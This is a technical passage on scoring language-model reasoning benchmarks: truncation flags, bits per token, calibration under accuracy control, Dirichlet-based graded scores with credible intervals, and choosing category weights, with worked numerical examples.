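The software that runs a language model returns a short label with each completion that gives the reason it ended. The label is usually "stop" if the model produced its end marker and "length" if it reached the token limit. Hariri and colleagues convert this label into a flag called "repeated pattern", which is 0 for "stop" and 1 for anything else. They treat a 1 as a sign of degenerate output, and their schemes put every such completion in the invalid category, whatever answer it contains.

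The name fits only some of these completions. A model gets a 1 if it writes "let me check again" until it reaches the limit, but also if it reaches the limit while working through a long proof that needs 3,000 more tokens, or while checking a right answer it has already boxed. A model that repeats the same paragraph ten times and then stops normally gets a 0.

Kaiser and colleagues examined the last part of each truncated completion for repeated four-item sequences and for text copied from the prompt:

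| Benchmark | Truncated completions | Repeated text in the ending | Text copied from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad | 7,568 | 50% | 78% |
| ZebraLogic | 2,166 | 29% | 56% |
| ProofWriter | 573 | 8% | 14% |
| GSM8K | 334 | 7% | 18% |

Few of the truncated completions on GSM8K and ProofWriter can have ended in a tight loop of repeated text. Repetition was common on CogniLoad, but the puzzles repeat phrases, so a model can produce repeated text just by quoting them as it works.

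Another way to measure repetition is to compress the text with an ordinary file-compression program and divide the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text gives a low ratio. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average ratio over completions was 0.18, but it fell to 0.05 when longer completions counted for more, so the longest ones were the most repetitive. The ratio does not show whether the repetition was useful. In one CogniLoad completion, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went through more than 40 rules one by one, noting that each had left a person's underwear unchanged. This text compresses well even though the repetition was part of a genuine, if tedious, check.

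The token limit directly affects the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75% of the CogniLoad puzzles and ran out of tokens on 23%. If it had unlimited tokens and its results on the finished puzzles stayed the same, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 75% to 98%. Kaiser and colleagues therefore treat truncation as a property of the chosen limit rather than of the model. Their limit of 32,768 tokens covers both the prompt and the completion, so a long puzzle leaves less room for the answer. Hariri and colleagues apply the same limit to the completion alone. An evaluator can read a sample of truncated completions, or rerun those questions with a higher limit, to see whether the model was stuck in a loop or had more of its argument to write.

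The flag may also miss a truncation. MiMo-7B-RL has a completion rate of 100% on CogniLoad but an accuracy of 6%, which Kaiser and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning. However, its right answers averaged 2,045 tokens and its wrong ones 2,048, and 2,048 is a common token limit. These near-identical averages suggest that a lower limit cut off nearly all of its completions without triggering the flag. If so, the 6% is a poor measure of how well the model reasons. Plotting the lengths of all completions would reveal this kind of clustering.

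### Bits per token

The third kind of evidence is the probability that the model gave to its own tokens. Bits per token is the average negative base-2 logarithm of these probabilities:

b = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the completion and tᵢ is the i-th token. Suppose a completion has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.5. They contribute 1, 2, 0 and 1 bits, so the average is 1 bit per token. A lower value means that the model found the text more likely. Inference software usually reports natural logarithms, which the evaluator divides by 0.693 to get bits.

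The evaluator also needs to know whether the software reports probabilities before or after it applies the temperature. A token with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.32 bits. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.6 raised that probability to 0.91, which contributes only 0.14 bits. Mixing the two conventions would make one model look much more confident than another.

Hariri and colleagues treat low bits per token in the completion as a sign of confidence. They also calculate bits per token for the prompt, and a high value is meant to identify questions unlike the model's training text. For a given model, the prompt's value is the same in every trial, so it can distinguish between questions but not between answers to the same question. A low value for the prompt may also mean that the question was in the model's training data, so a right answer could be memorized.

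Bits per token reflects the probability a model assigns to an answer's wording as well as its content, so it doesn't give the probability that the answer is correct. An average of 0.15 bits corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.90, but the answer's chance of being correct may be much higher or lower. If the model splits its probability between "thus" and "so", that adds bits even when there is no uncertainty about the mathematics.

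Averaging over a long text also hides the steps that matter. Suppose one wrong digit in a 10,000-token completion makes the final answer wrong, and the model gave that digit a probability of 0.01. That token contributes 6.6 bits but raises the average by less than 0.001 bits per token.

Repetition also makes the measure misleading, because a model can easily predict a sentence it has already written many times. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.8 bits each and then repeats itself for 30,768 tokens at 0.01 bits each. The average is 0.06 bits per token, which looks like high confidence. Hariri and colleagues' flag removes such a completion if the loop runs to the token limit, but not if the model stops before then.

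Per-token likelihoods are hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the number 1024 a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. That is 3 bits per token for a model that treats the number as a single token, but 0.75 for one that splits it into four digits. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters avoids this problem. Token counts appear less sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. When Kaiser and colleagues measured length in characters instead of tokens, no model moved by more than one place in the efficiency ranking.

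Training can also lower bits per token without improving the answers. If developers train a model to write every solution in the same style, its next words become easier to predict. A low number of bits per token is therefore better evidence of a good answer when the completions being compared come from the same model.

### Using likelihood to find errors

*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) uses token probabilities to check reasoning while a model writes it. A small model generates several versions of the next step, and a program picks the one most similar to the rest. The system then takes the probability of the least probable token in that step, because an average could hide a single improbable token. It combines this with a measure of how much the step draws on the question and earlier steps, based on the model's attention (the weights it gives earlier tokens). If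 the combined score is too low, a larger model writes the step instead.

In one experiment the small model had 1.5 billion parameters and the large one 7 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 83.0 | 94.7 | 66.8 | 40.6 |
| Both models, probability check only | 83.2 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 39.7 |
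| Both models, probability and attention checks | 85.4 | 95.8 | 69.4 | 41.2 |

With the probability check alone, the small and large models together did about as well as the large model by itself, even though the small model wrote part of the text. This suggests that low probabilities help identify the steps that need the large model. But the evidence is indirect, because choosing among several versions of each step may explain some of the result. Purohit and colleagues also measure the accuracy of the whole system, which does not show how often an improbable token marks a mistake.

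The probability of the least likely token is a more useful signal for a short step than for a whole completion. If one token in 1,000 is improbable for harmless reasons, a step of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing one. A completion of 10,000 tokens almost certainly contains one, even if its answer is right.

### When log-probabilities are not available

An evaluator can get token counts and stop labels even for closed models, which companies offer only through an interface. Calculating bits per token requires token log-probabilities, which a company may withhold, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. An interface may also return log-probabilities for the completion but not for the prompt. Some models' reasoning is also hidden, so the probabilities for the visible answer leave out most of the text, and the compression test is impossible.

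Running the completion through an open model would give a bits-per-token value, but that value would measure how likely the text is under the open model, not how confident the original model was. Agreement across repeated trials, known as self-consistency, is a better substitute and requires no token probabilities. If 60 of 80 trials give the same final answer, the agreement of 0.75 can serve as a measure of confidence in that answer. An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

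### Comparing confidence between models

Confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Another measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower values are better on both measures.

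Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that these measures also depend on accuracy. Suppose two models always report 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.41. The more accurate model scores better even though both always report the same confidence. A graded score that penalises confident wrong answers has the same weakness, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to penalise.

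Yang and colleagues control for accuracy in three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly.
- Distribution alignment keeps all the questions but reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other's. To bring a model from 80% to 50%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.
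- Candidate alignment has both models rate the same pool of answers, including each other's.

The researchers compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five benchmarks. They measured confidence by the number a model stated, by self-consistency, or by the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They did not test bits per token.

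The effect can be large. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41.4%. These are their calibration errors, in percentage points, when they stated their confidence as a number:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No control for accuracy | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Instance alignment | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Distribution alignment | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Candidate alignment | 28.4 | 18.6 |

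The larger model loses its advantage under instance alignment and is clearly worse under distribution alignment, but it remains better at rating a shared pool of answers. At least one of the three methods changed the winner in about 72% of 120 such comparisons. Instance and distribution alignment agreed on whether to change the winner in 79% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues also extended their approach to answers with partial credit and tested it on two datasets, but they say graded answers need broader testing.

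The original ranking can still be correct when controlling for accuracy reverses it. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, so its calibration error is 0. Another is right 50% of the time and always reports 60%, for an error of 0.10. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 50% raises its error to 0.30, which puts it second. Yet anyone who used it on the original questions could have relied on its stated confidence. The uncontrolled error is the relevant figure for anyone who will use one model on similar questions. Controlling for accuracy is more useful for finding out whether a model scores better because of how it assigns confidence or because it is right more often.

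## How are the signals turned into categories and one score?

An evaluator logs the signals for each completion, tests them against thresholds, assigns a category, counts the categories for each question and takes a weighted average. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri and colleagues) adds a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of this average. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method but changes some details, a few of which affect what a scheme measures.

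### From nine signals to a category

Both papers log nine signals per completion. The last column of this table gives invented values for the third trial in the earlier example, where the model boxed a wrong number after 9,000 tokens.

| Signal | Possible values | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer present | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Answer matches the reference answer | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Token ratio | 0 to 1 | 0.27 |
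| "Repeated pattern" flag | 0 if the model stopped normally, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Bits per token of the prompt | 0 or more | 1.90 |
| Bits per token of the completion | 0 or more | 0.21 |
| Verifier's probability of "correct" | 0 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Verifier's probability of "wrong" | 0 to 1 | 0.88 |
| Verifier's probability of "invalid" | 0 to 1 | 0.04 |

True-or-false conditions then reduce the numbers to statements such as "wrong" or "short". Several of the thresholds are percentiles. The 40th percentile, for example, is the value that separates the lowest 40% of completions from the rest. These are the main conditions in *Don't Pass@k*:

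| Condition | True if |
|---|---|
| Invalid | the flag is 1, or the probability of "invalid" is at least 0.5 |
| Confident | the completion's bits per token are at or below the 40th percentile |
| Confidently wrong | the answer is wrong and its bits per token are at or below the 60th percentile for wrong answers |
| Unusual prompt | the prompt's bits per token are at or above the 90th percentile |
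| Short, medium or long | the token ratio is at or below the 33rd percentile, between the 33rd and the 66th, or above the 66th |
| Verifier confident | the probability of "correct" is at least 0.6 |

A scheme combines these conditions into categories. The table gives four schemes in full, with the 2026 paper's utility weights in parentheses. The second scheme appears in that paper as "Conservative".

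| Category | Format Aware | Conf-Wrong Penalty | Efficiency-Adjusted | Verifier-Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | invalid (0) | invalid (0) | invalid (0) | flag is 1 (0) |
| 1 | wrong, no box (0.10) | wrong, confident (−0.10) | wrong, short (0.10) | "invalid" most probable (0) |
| 2 | wrong, boxed (0.05) | wrong, not confident (0.05) | wrong, medium (0.07) | "wrong" most probable (0.10) |
| 3 | right, no box (0.90) | right (1) | wrong, long (0.03) | "correct" most probable (1) |
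| 4 | right, boxed (1) | | right, short (1) | |
| 5 | | | right, medium (0.92) | |
| 6 | | | right, long (0.85) | |

Suppose the 40th percentile is 0.25 bits for all completions and the 60th percentile is 0.30 bits for the wrong ones. Trial 3 is wrong, boxed and of medium length, and at 0.21 bits it counts as confident. Its score is 0.05 under Format Aware, −0.10 under Conf-Wrong Penalty, 0.07 under Efficiency-Adjusted and 0.10 under Verifier-Only.

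The other schemes in *Don't Pass@k* follow the same pattern. OOD Robustness, for example, separates answers to unusual prompts from the rest, and Strict Compliance treats a right answer without a box as wrong. Two of the twelve schemes, Exact Match and Length-Robust, use the same three categories of invalid, wrong and right. For the 2026 paper, Hariri and colleagues designed 25 schemes, found that many were near-duplicates, and kept eight.

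### Conflicts and gaps in the rules

In *Don't Pass@k*, a high probability of "invalid" puts a completion in category 0, as the flag does, even when the answer is right. If a model boxes the right number but the verifier gives 0.40 to "correct", 0.05 to "wrong" and 0.55 to "invalid", the completion gets the same category as endless repetition. For AIME's whole-number answers, a match with the reference answer is much better evidence of correctness than the output of a 3-billion-parameter verifier.

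Contextual calibration can cause this kind of error. Suppose the verifier gives a right answer logits of 3 for "correct", 0 for "wrong" and 1 for "invalid", which correspond to probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. If the content-free input has logits of 2, 0 and −1, subtracting them leaves 1, 0 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The correction has moved the answer into category 0. As explained earlier, a high baseline for "correct" isn't always a sign of bias.

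The override is defensible when the right number follows pages of incoherent text, since the model may have guessed it. But an evaluator who wants to penalise guesses can instead put right answers with a high probability of "invalid" in a separate category and choose its weight. The counts would then show how often the verifier's judgment conflicts with the reference answer. Without that category, even Exact Match with weights of 0, 0 and 1 differs from average accuracy, because it doesn't count right answers in category 0.

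Conf-Wrong Penalty has a different problem, which is that its first two categories can overlap or leave a gap. Category 1 uses the 60th percentile for wrong answers, whereas category 2 uses the 40th percentile for all completions. With the thresholds above, a wrong answer at 0.28 bits meets both conditions, so its category depends on which condition the program tests first. If the threshold for wrong answers were 0.20 instead, a wrong answer at 0.22 bits would meet neither. The 2026 paper describes the two categories as wrong with high confidence and wrong with low confidence. This leaves no gap if both use the same threshold, but the paper also keeps the separate condition for confidently wrong answers.

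The 2026 paper fixes a gap in Verifier-Only. The original version has categories for a "high" probability of each label but defines "high" only for "correct", as 0.6 or more, so a completion with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 has no clear category. The newer version uses the most probable label, so every completion gets a category. The 2026 paper describes Verifier-Only as a scheme without ground truth because the scheme ignores the exact-match result. But CompassVerifier's standard prompt includes the reference answer, so with that prompt the scheme isn't suitable for questions that have none.

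### Percentile thresholds

The two papers also describe the percentiles differently. *Don't Pass@k* takes the thresholds from each dataset but doesn't specify whether it pools the completions of all models. The 2026 paper computes every threshold separately for each model.

With separate thresholds, about a third of every model's completions are short, a third medium and a third long, however many tokens the model uses. Suppose two models each answer nine questions correctly. The concise model uses 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000 tokens, and the wordy one uses 11,000 to 19,000. These are their average scores under Efficiency-Adjusted:

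| How the evaluator sets the length thresholds | Concise model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each model | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| From both models together | 0.973 | 0.873 |
| From both models and a third that uses 21,000 to 29,000 tokens | 1.000 | 0.920 |

Separate thresholds for each model remove the penalty for wordiness, though they can still lower the score of a model whose right answers are longer than its own wrong ones. Pooled thresholds penalise wordiness, but they make a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. In the table, the wordy model's score rises by 0.047 when a wordier model is added. Fixed limits, such as 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, avoid both problems if the evaluator chooses them before seeing the results.

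Separate thresholds make more sense for bits per token, which are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. But they also fix the share of confident answers. Suppose the evaluator uses the 60th percentile of each model's own wrong answers, so that 60% of them count as confidently wrong. If no completions are invalid, p is the share of right answers, and the weights are −1 for confidently wrong, 0 for other wrong answers and 1 for right ones, the score is

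p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.6p − 0.6.

The score rises linearly with accuracy, so the scheme ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does. A model that is sure of all its mistakes gets the same penalty as one that is unsure of all of them. Invalid completions alter the formula, but they are unrelated to confidence.

The condition for unusual prompts has a similar flaw. With separate thresholds and 30 questions, three prompts count as unusual for every model, even one trained on the whole contest.

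### From counts to a score with an uncertainty

Once every completion has a category, the evaluator counts how many trials of each question fall into each one. For each question, the model has some unknown probability πₖ of producing a completion in category k, which the evaluator can only estimate from the counts because the number of trials is limited. The evaluator wants to estimate the weighted average Σₖ wₖπₖ, averaged over the questions, where wₖ is the weight of category k.

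Hariri and colleagues estimate it with Bayesian statistics. This approach starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before any data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, which describes the values that are plausible afterwards. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every set of probabilities that add up to 1. The density is proportional to

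Πₖ πₖ^(aₖ − 1),

where the evaluator chooses the numbers aₖ. If they all equal 1, the density is constant, and every set of probabilities is equally plausible. This is the uniform prior.

Suppose nₖ of a question's N trials fall in category k. The probability of these counts is proportional to Πₖ πₖ^nₖ. Multiplying this probability by the uniform prior gives a posterior proportional to Πₖ πₖ^((nₖ + 1) − 1), which is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters νₖ = nₖ + 1. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding one completion, or pseudo-count, to every category.

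With K categories, the parameters add up to T = N + K. The posterior mean of πₖ is pₖ = νₖ/T. Its variance is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(T + 1), and the covariance between categories j and k is −pⱼpₖ/(T + 1). It is negative because a higher probability for one category leaves less for the others. Combining these with the weights gives the mean m and variance v of the score for one question:

m = Σₖ wₖpₖ

v = (Σₖ wₖ²pₖ − m²) / (T + 1)

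The score for a benchmark of M questions is the mean of the m values. The model treats the questions as independent, so their variances add:

μ = (1/M) Σ m

σ² = (1/M²) Σ v

Hariri and colleagues write the same formulas with each weight measured relative to the weight of category 0, which gives identical results. The calculation needs only the counts and no simulation.

The Dirichlet distribution doesn't require the categories to be ordered, so it suits schemes like Format Aware, where category 1 has a higher weight than category 2.

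### A worked example

Suppose there are four categories: invalid, confidently wrong, unsure and wrong, and correct. Their weights are 0, −1, 0 and 1. Two models answer two questions four times each, with these results:

| | Counts | Plain weighted mean | Counts plus 1 | Posterior mean m | Variance v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, question 1 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 0.250 | 0.0764 |
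| Model A, question 2 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 0.125 | 0.0399 |
| Model B, question 1 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 0.250 | 0.0764 |
| Model B, question 2 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | −0.50 | 1, 4, 1, 2 | −0.250 | 0.0764 |

For model A's first question, T is 4 + 4 = 8. The mean is (−2 + 4)/8 = 0.25. Squaring the weights turns −1 into 1, so Σ wₖ²pₖ = (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75, and the variance is (0.75 − 0.25²)/9 = 0.0764.

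Both models are right in four of eight trials, so each has an accuracy of 50%, but model B is confidently wrong four times and model A only once. The plain weighted means are 0.375 for A and 0 for B. The posterior means are 0.188 for A and 0 for B, with standard deviations of 0.171 and 0.195.

To find the probability that A is truly better, Hariri and colleagues treat both posteriors as normal distributions and divide the difference in means by its standard deviation:

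z = |μ_A − μ_B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) = 0.1875 / 0.2594 = 0.72

The ranking confidence is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, here 0.765. A therefore has about a three in four chance of being better on these two questions with these weights. The normal approximation is rough with only two questions and improves as the number of questions grows.

Scorio, an open-source library by Hariri and colleagues for Python, Julia and JavaScript, does these calculations. The evaluator supplies the results table of category numbers and a list of weights. The library returns μ and σ, and a companion function adds an interval. Scorio's Pass@k functions, by contrast, accept only right-or-wrong results.

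The Python code can handle graded scores incorrectly when the evaluator leaves out the weights. If the table then contains only 0s and 1s, the code treats 1 as correct. Under Exact Match, 0 means invalid and 1 means wrong, so a model with no right answers would get credit for every wrong one. Supplying the full list of weights each time prevents this.

### Why the ranking is the same as for the plain mean

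Under the uniform prior, each νₖ is nₖ + 1, so the posterior mean splits into two parts:

μ = (Σₖ wₖ)/(N + K) + (N/(N + K)) · a,

where a is the plain weighted mean. The first part is the same for every model, and the second multiplies every model's mean by the same positive number. Models with equal numbers of trials therefore keep the same order. In the example, the weights add up to 0 and N/(N + K) is 4/8, so μ is exactly half of a. With 80 trials and four categories, the factor is 0.95.

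The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing it by that factor gives the uncertainty of the plain mean. Model A could be reported as 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.341, and Model B as 0 with a standard deviation of 0.391. The z-score and ranking confidence stay the same. The Bayesian form adds this measure of uncertainty to the weighted mean, along with the option of using earlier results as a prior.

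Ranking models by posterior mean instead of plain mean can change their order if they have different numbers of trials. Suppose one model answers a question correctly in both of its trials, and another does so in nine out of ten. Their plain means are 1 and 0.9. With binary scoring and a uniform prior, their posterior means are 3/4 = 0.75 and 10/12 ≈ 0.83, so the second model ranks first.

### When the uniform prior is not neutral

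With few trials, the prior can strongly affect the size of the score. Suppose a model answers each of 30 questions once and gets them all right. With binary scoring, every question has a posterior mean of 2/3, and the average has a standard deviation of only 0.043. The 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.75, which excludes the model's observed accuracy of 1.

This is because the prior makes every success rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible for each question, independently of the others. Averaged over 30 questions, high and low rates tend to cancel out, so the prior puts most of its weight on an overall accuracy near 0.5. Converting back to the plain mean gives an estimate of 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.129.

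The number of categories also affects the estimated accuracy. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) merges categories by adding their Dirichlet parameters. In its worked example, merging the three categories other than "correct" gives the merged category three pseudo-counts and leaves "correct" with one, so a uniform prior over four categories starts from an accuracy of 25%. Model A's estimated accuracy is 0.375 under the four-category posterior, but 0.5 under a binary model with a uniform prior. When there are few trials, posterior means from schemes with different numbers of categories shouldn't be compared.

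A hierarchical model reduces the first problem by learning from all the questions together. If a language model answers 29 questions correctly, the estimate for the thirtieth rises. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses this kind of pooling for programming tasks with few completions each.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) also uses a hierarchical model for grades, implemented in software from UK AISI. The model accounts for the order of grades such as 0 to 10, and falls back on a Dirichlet model when an order would be inappropriate. It estimates the most common grade rather than a weighted mean. Two language models can have the same most common grade even if one makes confident mistakes far more often, so this estimate can't replace a graded score.

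### Credible intervals and calling a winner

A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the prior. Scorio uses μ ± 1.96σ for a 95% interval. In the worked example, this gives −0.15 to 0.52 for model A and −0.38 to 0.38 for model B. This normal approximation can produce limits outside the possible range of scores. Scorio can cut them off at bounds the evaluator sets.

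The project page for *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives two rules for declaring a winner. The first requires that the credible intervals don't overlap, and the second requires that z exceed a chosen threshold, such as 1.645. The first rule is much stricter. If two models have the same standard deviation, their 95% intervals separate only when z exceeds 2.77, which corresponds to a ranking confidence of 0.997, compared with 0.95 for a threshold of 1.645. An evaluator should choose one rule before looking at the results, because a z-score of 2 is a tie under the first rule and a win under the second.

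To rank many models, Hariri and colleagues sort them by posterior mean and give neighbours the same rank if the z-score between them is below the threshold. This can tie models that clearly differ. Suppose three models score 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each pair of neighbours has a z-score of 1.41, so all three share a rank, even though the first and third have a z-score of 2.83. A table with the ranking confidence for every pair would show the difference.

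It takes many trials to rank models with similar success rates. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213 on 30 questions. After 80 trials per question, the posterior means put them in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching a z-score of 1.645 took about 199 trials per question. When ties were allowed, the 20 real models tested on AIME 2025 fell into only 11 distinct ranks after 80 trials.

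An evaluator can also use the width of the interval to decide when to stop sampling. The basic rule in Pilditch's software is to stop once a 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width. Pilditch tested the software on nine evaluations, three of which used grades from 0 to 10. Each evaluation had about 200 questions, with ten trials per question. Using a width of 0.05, with extra rules for grades and for intervals that had stopped shrinking, would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average.

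### Using earlier results as a prior

An evaluator can replace the uniform prior with results from a related model or an earlier run. Each earlier trial adds one to the count of its category, just as a new trial does. In an example in Scorio's documentation, two questions have five trials each and three categories with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding two earlier trials per question raises the score from 0.563 to 0.575 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.092 to 0.084.

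The standard deviation falls because the formula treats the earlier results as equally relevant, whether or not they are. Hariri and colleagues tested this with eight simulated models and slightly changed versions of each. Using the original models' results as a prior improved the ranking of the new versions when these had few trials. With 16 earlier trials per question, however, this prior eventually gave a worse ranking than a uniform prior.

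In the 2026 paper, Hariri and colleagues set the prior for sampled completions using one completion per question from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They scored answers as right or wrong and used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking after one sampled trial with the ranking after 80. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The greedy prior raised tau by 0.020 on AIME 2024, 0.008 on AIME 2025 and 0.049 on a contest from Brown University. It lowered tau by 0.022 on the hardest benchmark, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, where greedy and sampled rankings agreed least. With the prior, results varied less from trial to trial on all four benchmarks, so a more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

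### What the interval covers

The interval describes how much the score could vary if the same model answered the same questions again. Neither the interval nor the ranking confidence of 0.765 accounts for the choice of questions. Model A's lead in the worked example comes entirely from question 2, and a different second question might have removed it.

When each question is run many times, the choice of questions often causes more uncertainty than random variation between trials. Suppose a model's success rates on 30 questions average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between questions. After 80 trials per question, random variation between trials gives the average a standard deviation of about 0.006. If the 30 questions are a random sample from a large pool, their selection contributes a standard deviation of about 0.073, which is twelve times as large and would not shrink with more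 trials.

The first figure is enough to say that a model does better on AIME 2025, but a claim about contest mathematics in general needs both. When two models answer the same questions, part of the second kind of uncertainty cancels out, since a hard question lowers both scores. The evaluator can measure what remains by checking how much the difference between the models' scores varies from question to question.

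The formula also assumes that trials are independent, so a server fault that affects every trial in a run would make the interval too narrow. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple random sampling predicts, especially when models work as agents. Some of the extra variation may arise because different questions are hard for different models, which Hariri and colleagues already allow for by giving each model its own probabilities on each question. Running the trials on several days and comparing the daily averages would help show how much variation this doesn't explain.

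## How should the categories be weighted?

Running more trials narrows the credible interval but doesn't improve the weights. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't correct for a badly specified scheme.

### What a weight means

If an evaluator doubles every weight and then adds 5, every model's score doubles and then rises by 5, because the shares of its completions in the categories add up to 1. The ranking stays the same, and so does the z-score between any two models, since the difference in their scores and its standard deviation both double. The weights (0, 0.7, 1), (0, 7, 10) and (−7, 0, 3) therefore represent the same preferences. In all three, the middle category lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best, and only such ratios of differences between weights affect the ranking.

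An evaluator can therefore always set the worst category to 0 and the best to 1, and then only has to choose a weight for each category in between. With three categories, that is a single number.

Decision theorists find these numbers by asking about gambles. A right answer is the best outcome and scores 1, a wrong answer is the worst and scores 0, and no answer falls in between. The evaluator chooses between getting no answer for certain and a gamble that gives a right answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise. The gamble looks better when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0. The weight for no answer is the value of p at which the evaluator has no preference, because no answer is then worth the same as the gamble, which averages p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. This weight might be 0.1 for someone who checks every answer and 0.95 for someone who has to act on unchecked answers.

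Frequencies are often easier to think about. For example, the evaluator can consider whether they would rather have 100 missing answers, or 70 right and 30 wrong answers. Frequencies also suit a graded score, which is an average over many completions.

With more categories, the evaluator repeats the question for each category between the best and the worst, and can then check the answers against each other. Suppose a long right answer has a weight of 0.8, a missing answer 0.4 and a wrong answer 0. A missing answer should then be worth exactly as much as a 50% chance of a long right answer and a 50% chance of a wrong one. If the evaluator disagrees, at least one weight needs to change.

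### When the weights decide the winner

Here are invented results for two models with 100 completions each:

| | Right, short | Right, long | Wrong | Score if "long" = 0.95 | Score if "long" = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 0.645 | 0.635 |

A short right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Model A wins if a long right answer scores 0.95, and model B wins if it scores 0.85. Both weights are sensible, since the first might suit a researcher with a few hard problems and the second a company that pays for millions of tokens. The two models tie at 0.90. If the evaluator reports this break-even weight, readers can compare it with their own weight to see which model wins for them.

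Some pairs of models rank in the same order under any sensible weights. To check whether a pair does, the evaluator orders the categories from best to worst and calculates, for each category, the share of each model's completions that fall in that category or a better one. If one model's share is at least as high at every level, it scores at least as high under any weights that never give a worse category more credit than a better one. In the table, model B has more short right answers (55% vs. 10%) but model A has more right answers overall (70% vs. 65%), so their ranking depends on the weights.

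### Weights that reward the wrong thing

Hariri and colleagues suggest example weights for their Format Aware scheme of 0 for an invalid completion or an unboxed wrong answer, 1 for a boxed wrong answer, 2 for an unboxed right answer and 3 for a boxed right answer. A boxed wrong answer thus earns a third of the maximum. An evaluator who accepts these weights should value it the same as a one-in-three chance of a boxed right answer and a two-in-three chance of an invalid completion.

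Giving 3 points for a correct boxed answer, 1 for a wrong boxed answer and 0 for a wrong unboxed answer can rank a less accurate model higher, and few people who want correct answers would agree with that ranking. A model that boxes every answer and is right 40% of the time scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. A model that is right 50% of the time, but leaves out the box when it is wrong, scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

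Hariri and colleagues describe these weights as a mild reward for good formatting when the answer is correct, but the weights also give wrong answers an extra point for being boxed. The weights in their 2026 paper instead give a wrong answer less credit if it is boxed. That makes more sense if a program reads boxed answers and acts on them. Some credit for the box could still be reasonable in a test of whether models follow instructions.

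Another mistake is to use the category numbers as weights, since they are only labels. Under Efficiency-Adjusted, a model that writes only short answers (1 if wrong, 4 if right) and gets half of them right would average 2.5. One that writes only long answers (3 if wrong, 6 if right) and gets 40% right would average 4.2, although it is less accurate and uses more tokens. In the Conf-Calibrated scheme, an unsure wrong answer is numbered 1 and a confident wrong answer 2, so using these numbers as weights would reward misplaced confidence.

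Using category numbers as scores can mislead even when the categories are numbered from worst to best, because it spaces them equally. Under Exact Match, for example, a wrong answer would get half the score of a right one.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

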